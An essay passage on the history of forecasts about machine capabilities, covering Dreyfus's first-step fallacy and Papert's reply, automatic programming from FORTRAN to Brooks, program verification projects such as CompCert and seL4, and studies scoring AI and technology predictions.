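### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In his paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that translation, chess and theorem proving had all shown quick success with simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree was making "tangible progress" toward the moon, since each branch brought him closer, even though no tree is tall enough to reach it. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy and credited Bar-Hillel with the idea. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made the same complaint about recent machine victories at chess and Go, according to Discover Magazine.

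The first-step argument shows that an early success doesn't guarantee that a method will reach its goal, but the success can still be evidence. It is evidence for the method if it is more likely when the method can reach the goal than when it can't. This is usually true, because a method that can reach the goal should manage the first step, while some methods that can't will fail immediately. The evidence is weaker when the first step is easy even for methods that can't reach the goal.

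Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start by giving a method a 10 per cent chance of reaching the goal, and that any method able to reach it is certain to pass the first step. Bayes' theorem then gives its chance after it has passed:

| Chance that a hopeless method passes the first step | Chance of reaching the goal, given a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

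Dreyfus's example of climbing a tree to reach the moon belongs in the bottom row, because a person could climb the tree whether or not the method could ever reach the moon. The Georgetown demonstration was not much stronger evidence, since its designers had picked sentences that a tiny dictionary could cover. The Logic Theorist gave stronger evidence, because its theorems came from an existing book and it failed to prove 14 of them, so success was not guaranteed. But the test covered elementary logic, and it gave much weaker evidence about chess or sick-leave policies.

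To conclude that a method will fail, and not just that its success isn't guaranteed, a sceptic must also assume that it will meet a different kind of obstacle, one it cannot overcome. Dreyfus asked whether AI was like an object approaching the speed of light, with each gain harder than the last, or whether it faced "a discontinuity", and he argued for the discontinuity.

Dreyfus thought the obstacle was working out which facts are relevant. As he understood it, a digital computer must deal with facts explicitly and one at a time. Somebody betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally what matters is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus argued that people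 keep this background at the edge of awareness and notice what matters. A chess player "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board before calculating any moves. People can also tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and can leave a word's meaning vague until they need to settle it.

From this Dreyfus concluded that computers could handle rote learning and simple formal systems, such as elementary logic and checkers, but not everyday activities such as ordinary language. They could make only a little progress on complex formal systems such as chess, because the number of possible continuations grows too fast to search. He thought computers were already near these limits, and that going beyond them would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

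Dreyfus's later book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argues that the obstacle also involves the body. In its preface, Anthony Oettinger, a pioneer of machine translation who had grown pessimistic about it, explains the argument that people grasp a situation as a whole because they have bodies with which they cope with it. He also gives the rival interpretation, that slow progress might be "the normal price" of solving very difficult problems. Slow progress alone doesn't establish which interpretation is right.

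### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, responded furiously in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing Dreyfus of treating the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure could work. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a computer cannot work out a word's meaning from its context, because the context consists of other words whose meanings must also be worked out. Papert answered with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone is enough to find x or y, but solving them together gives x = 100 and y = 1.

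Papert's second objection was that Dreyfus ignored quantity. A task that had defeated the computers of the 1950s might still be possible for a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Dreyfus also compared machines with an idealised human being, since most people at the races don't know about the horse's allergy either.

The reply argued instead that the early programs were poor because they were small, full of errors and often the work of one or two people. Papert expected an intelligent machine to need a great deal of knowledge, and therefore a lot of labour and money. On that view, a poor result from a tiny experiment is weak evidence that such a machine is impossible, and scientists may reasonably use success in a limited area as a guide to what to try next.

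Papert also arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and the program won easily. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and he protested that he had only been describing the programs that existed then. That is literally true, but he had used their weakness as evidence that AI was near its limits.

None of this showed that machines would soon match people. Papert had shown that Dreyfus's argument for a barrier was weak, but a barrier could still exist. He also admitted that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with language.

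### How the forecasts ended

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Translation in important fields | 1957 to 1959 | Narrow uses from the 1970s; routine general use from the 2010s |
| World chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably 1996; many by 2026 |
| Music of aesthetic value | 1967 | Disputed, since critics share no standard |
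| Psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Did not happen |
| Any work a person can do | 1985 | Not yet, in December 2026 |

Translation, chess and theorem proving, the tasks at the centre of the argument, all turned out to be possible for machines. The forecasts were decades early, but a sceptic who had said "never" would have been wrong about all three. The first-step argument, however, concerns whether the original method would eventually succeed, and the answer differs across the three cases.

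Chess is the best case for the optimists. IBM's Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with criteria its designers had largely written by hand. It was an ordinary digital system doing what Dreyfus called "counting out", on an enormous scale. In chess, then, the supposed difference in kind was a difference in degree, as Papert had suggested. But Newell and Simon's idea that programs should search selectively, as people do, did less well. They believed a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, and Deep Blue won by searching vastly more. An early hint of this came from logic, where the mathematician Hao Wang wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes.

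The first important new theorem proved by a program arguably came in 1996, when EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP was fairly similar to the early theorem provers, since it also searched through formal steps. The AI models that proved important theorems in 2026 differed from these programs because they had learned from text and from practice on problems, without anyone writing rules of thumb for them.

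Hand-written rules, the original method of machine translation, worked for restricted material such as Canadian weather bulletins but not for translation in general. General translation improved when researchers stopped writing the rules. From the late 1980s they had computers estimate, from large collections of existing translations, which words and phrases correspond. In the 2010s neural networks replaced this approach. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the output matches the examples. LLMs are neural networks too, and they have no trouble with the box in the pen, although people still check machine translations where a mistake would be serious.

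Bar-Hillel had described this route surprisingly well. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that full automation at high accuracy would need storage for "trillions of bits", programs that learn, or both. An LLM learns, and one with 100 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits. In his 1960 survey he again doubted that a machine unable to learn could translate consistently well. But he also thought that researchers overrated statistics, and he claimed to have almost proved that the goal was unattainable "altogether". He was right to object to hand-written rules, but wrong to rule out machines that got their knowledge of the world some other way.

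That knowledge was still necessary. Thirty-five years later, Macklovitch (1995) treated the pen sentence as showing that a translator needs facts from outside the text and the ability to reason with them. An LLM acquires enough of both from its training to choose the right meaning of "pen", without anyone compiling the encyclopedia.

Dreyfus was partly right as well. Neural networks don't work through an explicit list of relevant facts, and strong chess programs now use them to judge which moves deserve attention, which is close to zeroing in. But neural networks run on digital computers and most have no body, so he put the boundary in the wrong place. Papert had no better idea of the eventual method. He mocked the "romantic kind of cyberneticist" who expected intelligence to emerge from self-organising or randomly connected machines. Neural networks start from random numbers and organise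 themselves in training, so they are closer to those machines than to anything he recommended.

He was right about capacity, though even his million was far too low. The IBM 701 used at Georgetown did 2,000 multiplications a second. One current AI chip does hundreds of trillions, over a hundred billion times as many. Without an increase on that scale, no one could have trained a network on most of the text people have published.

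A forecast that machines will do a task is therefore more likely to come true than a forecast that the present method will do it, because a later invention could also do the task. Dostert's six rules were poor evidence for either forecast. A sceptic who finds something that LLMs cannot learn would have a strong argument against LLMs and a good reason to expect delay, but to rule out machines altogether, the sceptic would still have to show that no other method could provide it.

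## What became of earlier promises to make programming and program proofs easy?

The early translation and chess programs took a lot of work to write, and forecasters soon expected computers to take over that work too. In 1954 most programmers wrote in the machine's own instructions, or in short codes for them. To add two numbers, a programmer wrote one instruction to fetch the first from a numbered place in memory, another to add the second, and a third to store the result. *Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), the notes for a course at MIT, divides programming into eight steps, from analysing the problem to analysing the results. It calls three of them (coding, typing and debugging) "essentially routine operations" that a computer might do.

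### FORTRAN

IBM designed the FORTRAN language so that a scientist could write something close to an ordinary formula and have a program called a compiler translate it into machine instructions. In its preliminary report, IBM (1954) estimated that a hand-coded program would contain five to twenty times as many characters as the same program in FORTRAN, and predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

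The accompanying cost estimate was more modest. Out of every dollar that a computer centre spent on solving a problem, IBM reckoned that

- less than 25 cents went on analysing the problem and planning the program
- more than 25 cents went on people's time for coding and debugging
- about 25 cents went on machine time for debugging
- about 25 cents went on running the finished program

Even eliminating coding and debugging completely would have cut the cost of solving the problem by only a little over half, to less than 50 cents, because somebody still had to analyse the problem and the machine still had to run.

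John Backus, who led the project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that his team expected to finish the compiler in about six months, and kept expecting to finish that soon for more than two years, until April 1957. He calls their view of debugging "hopelessly optimistic". Because of it, the first version was poor at finding mistakes in the programs it translated. A compiler can report a missing comma, but it cannot detect that the programmer should have subtracted instead of added. Some debugging is routine, as the MIT notes assumed, but it can also involve discovering that the plan was wrong.

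The sceptics' predictions were also wrong. Earlier automatic programming systems had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, and programmers had concluded that nobody could automate the writing of efficient code. The efficiency of FORTRAN's output startled them. By the autumn of 1958, the compiler was producing more than half the instructions for the 66 or so IBM 704 computers then in use.

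### Programs without programmers

COBOL, a business language that a committee designed in 1959, used English words so that managers could read the programs, as in MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY. But somebody still had to decide whether the hours included overtime, and what to do when the rate changed in the middle of a week. By the early 1980s, software companies were selling report generators and "fourth-generation languages" to people who had never programmed, and the consultant James Martin had published *Application Development Without Programmers*.

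The software engineer David Parnas said in 1985 that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available", a remark quoted in *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986). In the 1940s, "automatic programming" meant a program that punched the right holes in a paper tape when somebody typed a short code. In the 1950s it meant compilers. Each time a machine took over a layer of detail, people stopped thinking of that layer as programming, and programmers moved up to the next one.

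Parnas's remark fits the languages better than the spreadsheet. Brooks observed that office workers routinely used spreadsheets and simple databases for jobs that had once needed a custom COBOL program, and that many of them could not have written a program. Firms had also begun to buy ready-made payroll and accounting packages. They had rejected such packages in the 1950s and 1960s because their own requirements were too specialised, and those requirements had not become simpler. A firm that bought a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford $250,000 for its own payroll program, but a firm that bought a $50,000 office machine could not, so it changed its payroll procedure to suit the package.

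Programmers therefore lost some of their old work, but the profession grew. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra recalled that when he married in 1957, Amsterdam refused to record him as a programmer because there was no such profession. The United States now has well over a million software developers. Dijkstra's explanation was that computers had become more than a thousand times as powerful, and "society's ambition to apply these machines grew in proportion". Similarly, Bessen's buyers of cotton cloth bought more as it got cheaper, for as long as they still wanted more.

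### Nine-tenths of the effort

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, argued in 1986 that no new tool was likely to repeat the compiler's success. He divided the difficulty of programming into an essential part, working out what the program must do and how its parts fit together, and an accidental part, expressing the result in a form a computer can run. In a payroll program, deciding how to treat a worker who changes jobs mid-month is essential, and keeping track of where the computer stores the tax table is accidental.

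Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard:

- A large program is complex, because programmers turn any repeated part into a single shared one, so the parts that remain are all different.
- It has to conform to rules and other systems that people designed without any common principle.
- Its users keep wanting changes.
- It has no natural shape that a designer could draw, as an architect draws a floor plan.

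Brooks then calculated how much a tool could speed up programming by removing accidental work. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to write, of which 60 are accidental. A tool that removes all 60 leaves 40, so the programmer works two and a half times as fast. A tenfold gain would require cutting the total to 10 hours, so at least 90 of the 100 would have to be accidental. Brooks doubted that the accidental share was close to nine-tenths.

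Brooks credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. By the same arithmetic, they must have removed at least 80 per cent of the effort of programming without them. That success made it harder for the next tool to produce a gain of the same size.

The arithmetic is correct, but Brooks said only that he believed conceptual work took up most of a programmer's time. He did not measure the accidental share. He predicted only that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years, and he allowed that many smaller ones together might. He was right about single developments, since by 1996 nobody had shown such a gain from any one tool.

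Brooks's calculation does not limit the gain from a tool that helps with the essential work. He considered AI, but in 1986 it consisted largely of expert systems, which applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. He thought they could help programmers in many ways, such as suggesting testing strategies, and he called it "no small contribution" to give beginners the experience of the best programmers. But he did not expect a tenfold gain from them. If an LLM can propose a design, or ask a client about the worker who changes jobs in mid-month, it reduces the essential hours as well.

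### Proof instead of debugging

In the early 1960s the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a way to avoid debugging. Programmers should prove that a program met its specification and have a computer check the proof, instead of trying the program on examples until it seemed to work.

Tony Hoare came to the same idea from practical experience. In *Assertions*, a memoir, he describes a compiler he wrote for the British company Elliott Brothers. Whenever a program looked up an item in a numbered list, the compiler made it check that the list had an item with that number. The check slowed programs down, but customers knew how often it caught mistakes and told Hoare they did not want the option of removing it. He wondered whether a compiler could catch other kinds of mistake if somebody defined precisely what each instruction meant.

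*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) gave rules for reasoning about programs. Its rule for changing a variable works backwards from the condition we want afterwards. Suppose an instruction adds 1 to x, and we want x ≥ 1 after it runs. Replacing x in that condition with its new value, x + 1, gives x + 1 ≥ 1, so x must be at least 0 before the instruction runs.

Loops are harder, because a program may repeat them any number of times. The programmer has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. For a loop that adds up a list of numbers, a suitable invariant is "the running total equals the sum of the numbers read so far". It is true at the start, when the program has read nothing and the total is zero. Each pass reads one more number and adds it to the total, so the statement remains true. When the loop ends, the program has read the whole list,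 so the total is correct.

That invariant is easy to find, but verifying an operating system requires people to find many less obvious ones and prove that every operation preserves them. Hoare recalled in *Retrospective* (2009) that he had hoped his axioms would enable programmers to "discharge their responsibility to write correct and efficient programs". According to a lecture for BCS, the British computing society, thirty years after he published the axioms programmers widely used statements like that invariant for testing and debugging, but seldom for proof.

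### Dijkstra's forecast for the 1970s

In his 1972 lecture, Dijkstra described a possible future that he admitted might seem "utterly fantastic". Well before the end of the decade, programmers would need only a few per cent of the labour to build the kind of system that was then straining their ability, and these systems would be almost free of bugs. Using 2 to 5 per cent of the labour would make programmers twenty to fifty times as productive, a far larger gain than compilers had brought.

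Dijkstra set three conditions for this revolution: people had to recognise the need for it, the economic pressure had to be strong, and it had to be technically feasible. He thought the first two already held. Attendees at an international conference in 1968 had openly admitted a "software crisis", and manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall tenfold, which would make software the dominant cost.

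On feasibility, Dijkstra recommended that programmers write only programs simple enough to reason about and develop each one together with its proof, which would save the time they spent removing bugs. He also rejected a supposed law that the effort of writing a program grows with the square of its length, so that a program ten times as long would take a hundred times the effort. He argued that with good abstractions it need take only ten times as much. His evidence was that he had looked for a reason why abstraction should fail and had not found one.

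The decade ended without software that was nearly free of bugs. Programmers adopted some of Dijkstra's discipline, and most gave up the "goto" instruction, which lets a program jump to any other point. Few wrote proofs. His first two conditions show that people wanted better methods, but not that those methods were feasible. Dijkstra was right, however, to warn in an aside that programming would remain very difficult because better tools would free people to attack problems that were still beyond them.

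### The objection of 1979

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that the effort to prove programs correct rested on a mistaken idea of mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, not because somebody has written out every logical step. This process tends to expose errors. A proof that a program is correct is long and dull, and concerns only that program, so nobody would read it and find its mistakes.

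They also doubted that success with small programs would carry over to large ones. Researchers had verified short textbook procedures, but the three saw no reason to think that verifying a large program would just mean adding up many small verifications. This is the first-step argument applied to proofs. They added that the specification of a real system would itself be long and messy.

Proof assistants largely resolved the first objection, since readers no longer have to check the steps. The objection still applies to specifications, which people have to read and judge. The doubt about size remained until somebody verified a large program.

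### Reliable software without proofs

Meanwhile, software grew without proofs. *Software quality* (2018) recounts that many people in the 1980s thought this impossible because bugs were common and any one of them might bring down a whole system. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) conceded that twenty years of such predictions had been wrong. Elsewhere in the mid-1990s, he called himself "the most mistaken" of the researchers who had expected programmers to welcome formal methods.

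Hoare cited rough estimates that professional programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. At that rate, ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year. He also cited an analysis of several thousand computer-related deaths, in which software errors explained only about ten.

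He credited careful management, design reviews, testing and the steady removal of bugs from products already in use. Testing should not have worked so well, since it covers only a few of a program's possible inputs. In one of his explanations, he compared bugs to two species of mosquito: a vicious kind that bites at once and gets swatted, and a more numerous gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Testing removes the bugs that show up quickly, and users tolerate the remaining ones because they rarely cause trouble.

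That explanation is weaker now because attackers look for the gentle bugs that ordinary users rarely meet, and since 1996 they have gained access to most of the world's computers through the internet. Hoare's count of deaths also leaves out stolen data and money. Proof is therefore needed more than he thought then, at least for software that attackers can reach.

In 2003 Hoare proposed the verifying compiler as a grand challenge for computer science. It would use automated reasoning to check that a program met the conditions its programmer had written into it, fulfilling a hope Hoare had formed at Elliott Brothers. Tools such as Dafny now do this for programs written in a suitable language. They find many routine proofs automatically, though the programmer must usually supply the invariants. In a blog post that borrowed Hoare's title, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, the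 computer scientist John Regehr wrote that proofs about real systems remained "almost unbelievably difficult" and had not entered mainstream practice. Programmers had instead adopted static analysis, which takes less effort and scans code for shallow errors without proving it correct.

### What people proved by hand

Two projects of the 2000s showed that people could verify substantial programs. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France wrote CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives its size as 42,000 lines of Rocq and the effort as about three person-years. By Leroy's breakdown, 14 per cent of those lines are the compiler, 10 per cent define the meaning of the languages involved, and 76 per cent are proof.

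The other project was the seL4 microkernel. The comparison of the two projects below assumes that a year has 220 working days and a person-year costs $200,000 (an invented round figure).

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of program | 8,700 (C) | about 5,900 (Rocq) |
| Lines in the proof assistant | 200,000 | 42,000, including the compiler |
| Person-years | 20 | 3, including writing the compiler |
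| Lines written per person-day | 45 | 64 |
| Working time per line of program | 4 hours | 54 minutes |
| Cost per line of program | $460 | $100 |

The two teams wrote at fairly similar speeds. The effort differed mainly because seL4 needed 23 lines of proof for each line of code, while CompCert needed between five and six. Leroy wrote his compiler in a language designed for proof, whereas seL4 is written in C, which lets a program alter almost any part of memory, so the prover had much more to rule out.

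Twenty person-years also overstates the work a second kernel would take. Gerwin Klein and the rest of the seL4 team reported that about nine of those years went into reusable tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof itself. They expected a similar kernel to take six, which would cut the time per line to a little over an hour. At the invented salary, that proof would still cost nearly $140 a line. According to *Production of Large Computer Programs* (1956), the common goal at a programming symposium in 1956 was to produce instructions for less than $1 a line, or about $8 in 2009 dollars.

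Few organisations could pay that for a large system. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines. At seL4's original rate, proving it correct would take over 90,000 person-years, even assuming, as Dijkstra did, that effort grows only in proportion to length. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write such proofs. He also explains that the proofs have few customers because, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proof that would remove them. Users, rather than the developer, often bear the cost of the bugs anyway. He and others expect LLMs to remove the cost of writing proofs.

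### Proving and deciding what to prove

CompCert and seL4 settled part of the 1979 argument by showing that a large verification was possible. The obstacle was the amount of work, most of which went into the proof: finding invariants, writing out the steps and training people to do both. Klein's team spent about four person-months on seL4's top-level specification, less than 2 per cent of the time they spent on the proof. Including the two person-years they spent on a prototype to work out the design, the total was about 12 per cent of the proof time.

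Both teams had chosen programs whose purpose experts could already state, which may explain why their figures seem to contradict Brooks, who wrote that the hardest part of the task is "arriving at a complete and consistent specification". Researchers had been building kernels of seL4's family since the 1990s, and a compiler's purpose is to preserve the meaning of the program it translates. A payroll system or a hospital's booking system has no such agreed purpose. Hoare observed that failed software projects had by far most often begun to fail while people were still working out the requirements. Brooks thought clients could not specify a modern program correctly until they had tried some versions of it. For such software, even a proof that took no effort would leave most of the difficulty unresolved.

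The effort of proof can also make it harder to decide what to prove. Brooks's remedy for uncertain requirements was to build a rough version, let the client use it, and revise. When every new line of code needs hours of proof, few teams have time to revise a verified program this way, so verification has suited software whose requirements rarely change. If proofs took less work, a team could revise more often, but the client would still have to notice that the program was doing the wrong thing.

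## Does the record show that automation is usually overestimated?

Most of the forecasts in the last three sections are famous, so they cannot show how often people overestimate machines. Measuring this requires forecasts that were not chosen for being memorable, all scored by the same rule.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known collection of forecasts is about AI. Researchers for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Armstrong used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave it a 50 per cent chance. When a forecaster used a phrase such as "during this century",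 Armstrong had to judge whether it meant a range or a deadline.

Armstrong and Sotala used the predicted dates to test two jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this because, of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts predicted AI no better than anyone else.

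That comparison rested on a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had read that way recorded how each forecaster reached the prediction, and "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster relied on an expert's intuition without giving further reasons. Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

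| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although each is small. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still argued that experts predict AI badly, because they disagree widely, many of their past predictions failed, and people seldom develop expertise at tasks like predicting AI. Those are good reasons to distrust the predicted dates, but only the failed predictions suggest that the dates are too early.

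Even the failed forecasts are weaker evidence of overestimation than they seem, because until human-level AI exists, a forecast of when it will arrive can fail but cannot succeed. A 2007 forecast of "twenty years" can't fail until 2027. The median predicted date in the database is 2030, so about half of its predictions are for dates that haven't arrived yet.

### How general was the early optimism?

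AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person from the database, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the median prediction put AI 30 years away, and that all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. The first forecasters were probably unusually optimistic, but the evidence for this is only six predictions.

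Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these statements to their sources and put the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date. Researchers later became more careful. Muehlhauser found that the boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems for narrow commercial tasks, and that the collection contained only three forecasts of a date for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn colleagues what would follow if they promised too much.

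A survey from 1972 gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, fifty years, is longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. She counts 63 people who answered this question, against eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the original database, which makes it hard to treat those eleven as typical.

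The survey has weaknesses. As AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes, Michie's paper gives little information about the method. Respondents also seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who thought 35 years might have picked 50. The 59 per cent who chose fifty years or less were too hopeful, since machines cannot yet do every kind of work that people do. But those who chose fifty are so far wrong by only four years, a much smaller error than the period's reputation for absurd optimism would suggest.

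### What people remember

Suppose that half of 100 forecasts fail, and that later writers quote 40 per cent of the failures, because they make good stories, but only 10 per cent of the successes. Readers then see 20 failures and 5 successes, which is a failure rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent.

We could correct for this if we knew how much more often writers quote failures than successes, but nobody has measured it. The same 80 per cent would correspond to a true failure rate of 29 per cent if they quoted failures ten times as often instead of four, and 80 per cent if they quoted both equally often, so we can't work out the true rate from a collection of quotations alone.

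Selection also happens before anyone is quoted, because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. For AI researchers, the medians were 2051 in public statements and 2062 in one survey. The comparison is rough, and about half of the surveys showed little difference.

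Some forecasts may also have been less extreme than people remember. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser lists other errors in the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon forecast that machines would do any work a person can do, but alongside that forecast he listed jobs in which people would keep an economic advantage.

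The roboticist Rodney Brooks found that he had exaggerated a forecast he was criticizing. In *AI: great expectations* (1988), he wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete within a year. When he reread the professor's paper in 2025, he found that the professor, Bernard Widrow, had described a machine that people would teach with examples instead of programming. Brooks admitted "overstating the things that I said he was overstating". He also conceded that LLMs now write programs from requests in English, and that machines now take dictation and translate, as predicted in a 1949 book he had mocked in the same essay. He still thought that nobody had good grounds for such forecasts when they were made.

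### Scores for technology in general

A few researchers have scored whole lists of technology forecasts, famous or not. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate these forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and he counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". Business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts scored highest, and human hibernation scored lowest.

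Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s publications, including an adventure novel. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists judged each forecast using public evidence, and could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti also summarise two earlier studies, one by Fye and colleagues on technology forecasts with different time horizons and one by Parente and Anderson-Parente on forecasts about mental health care.

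| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 100 innovations by 2000 | Judges' average rating "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Military technology, 81 forecasts for 2020 | A tested system exists, is on sale or is in use, even experimentally | 76% |
| Mental health care, 18 forecasts for 2011 | The development did or did not occur, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | The event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
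| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |

Much of the spread comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as "close" if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 was close only if the invention appeared between 2014 and 2026. An invention that appeared in 2010 counted as a miss, just like one that never appeared, so a score of 14 per cent shows that long-range dates are unreliable but not that they are too early.

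Kott and Perconti's rule was much more generous. A working system in any advanced country was enough for a forecast to count as correct, whether or not an army had bought it. That is a reasonable test of whether a machine can do something by a given date, but their 76 per cent doesn't measure how much work the machine took over. Their list also included some forecasts that contradicted each other. One author forecast an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another forecast that no such gun would be available.

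Kahn and Wiener provide the best evidence for the sceptic. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list of innovations, and Muehlhauser argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) that they expected about that share to come true. If so, they expected twice as many innovations as arrived.

But scoring a list of predicted inventions reveals errors in only one direction, because it penalizes the forecaster for inventions that fail to appear and not for important ones missing from the list. Such omissions matter, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it in enemy hands. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count omissions, which they consider just as serious as false predictions.

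Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject of the forecast. Albright's judges found about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, against less than half in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's study, accuracy averaged 87 per cent for technologies that gather or process information and 65 per cent for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright suggests that forecasts about computers did better because computers were already getting cheaper and more capable at a steady rate by 1967, and forecasters could extend that trend.

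### Forecasts that were too low

People have also confidently predicted that a machine would not be built. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a real flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine", and nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. Armstrong and Sotala open a chapter with a Boeing engineer's remark about a ten-passenger airliner: "There will never be a bigger plane built." These examples show only that confident forecasts have been wrong in both directions. They are no fairer a sample than the failed promises, because people quote both for being wrong.

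Forecasting contests avoid this problem because organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best system then scored 6.9 per cent. A colleague had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for AI. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

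In a 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) estimated the probability of AI results, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes of forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals.

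| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score (exams in many subjects), June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
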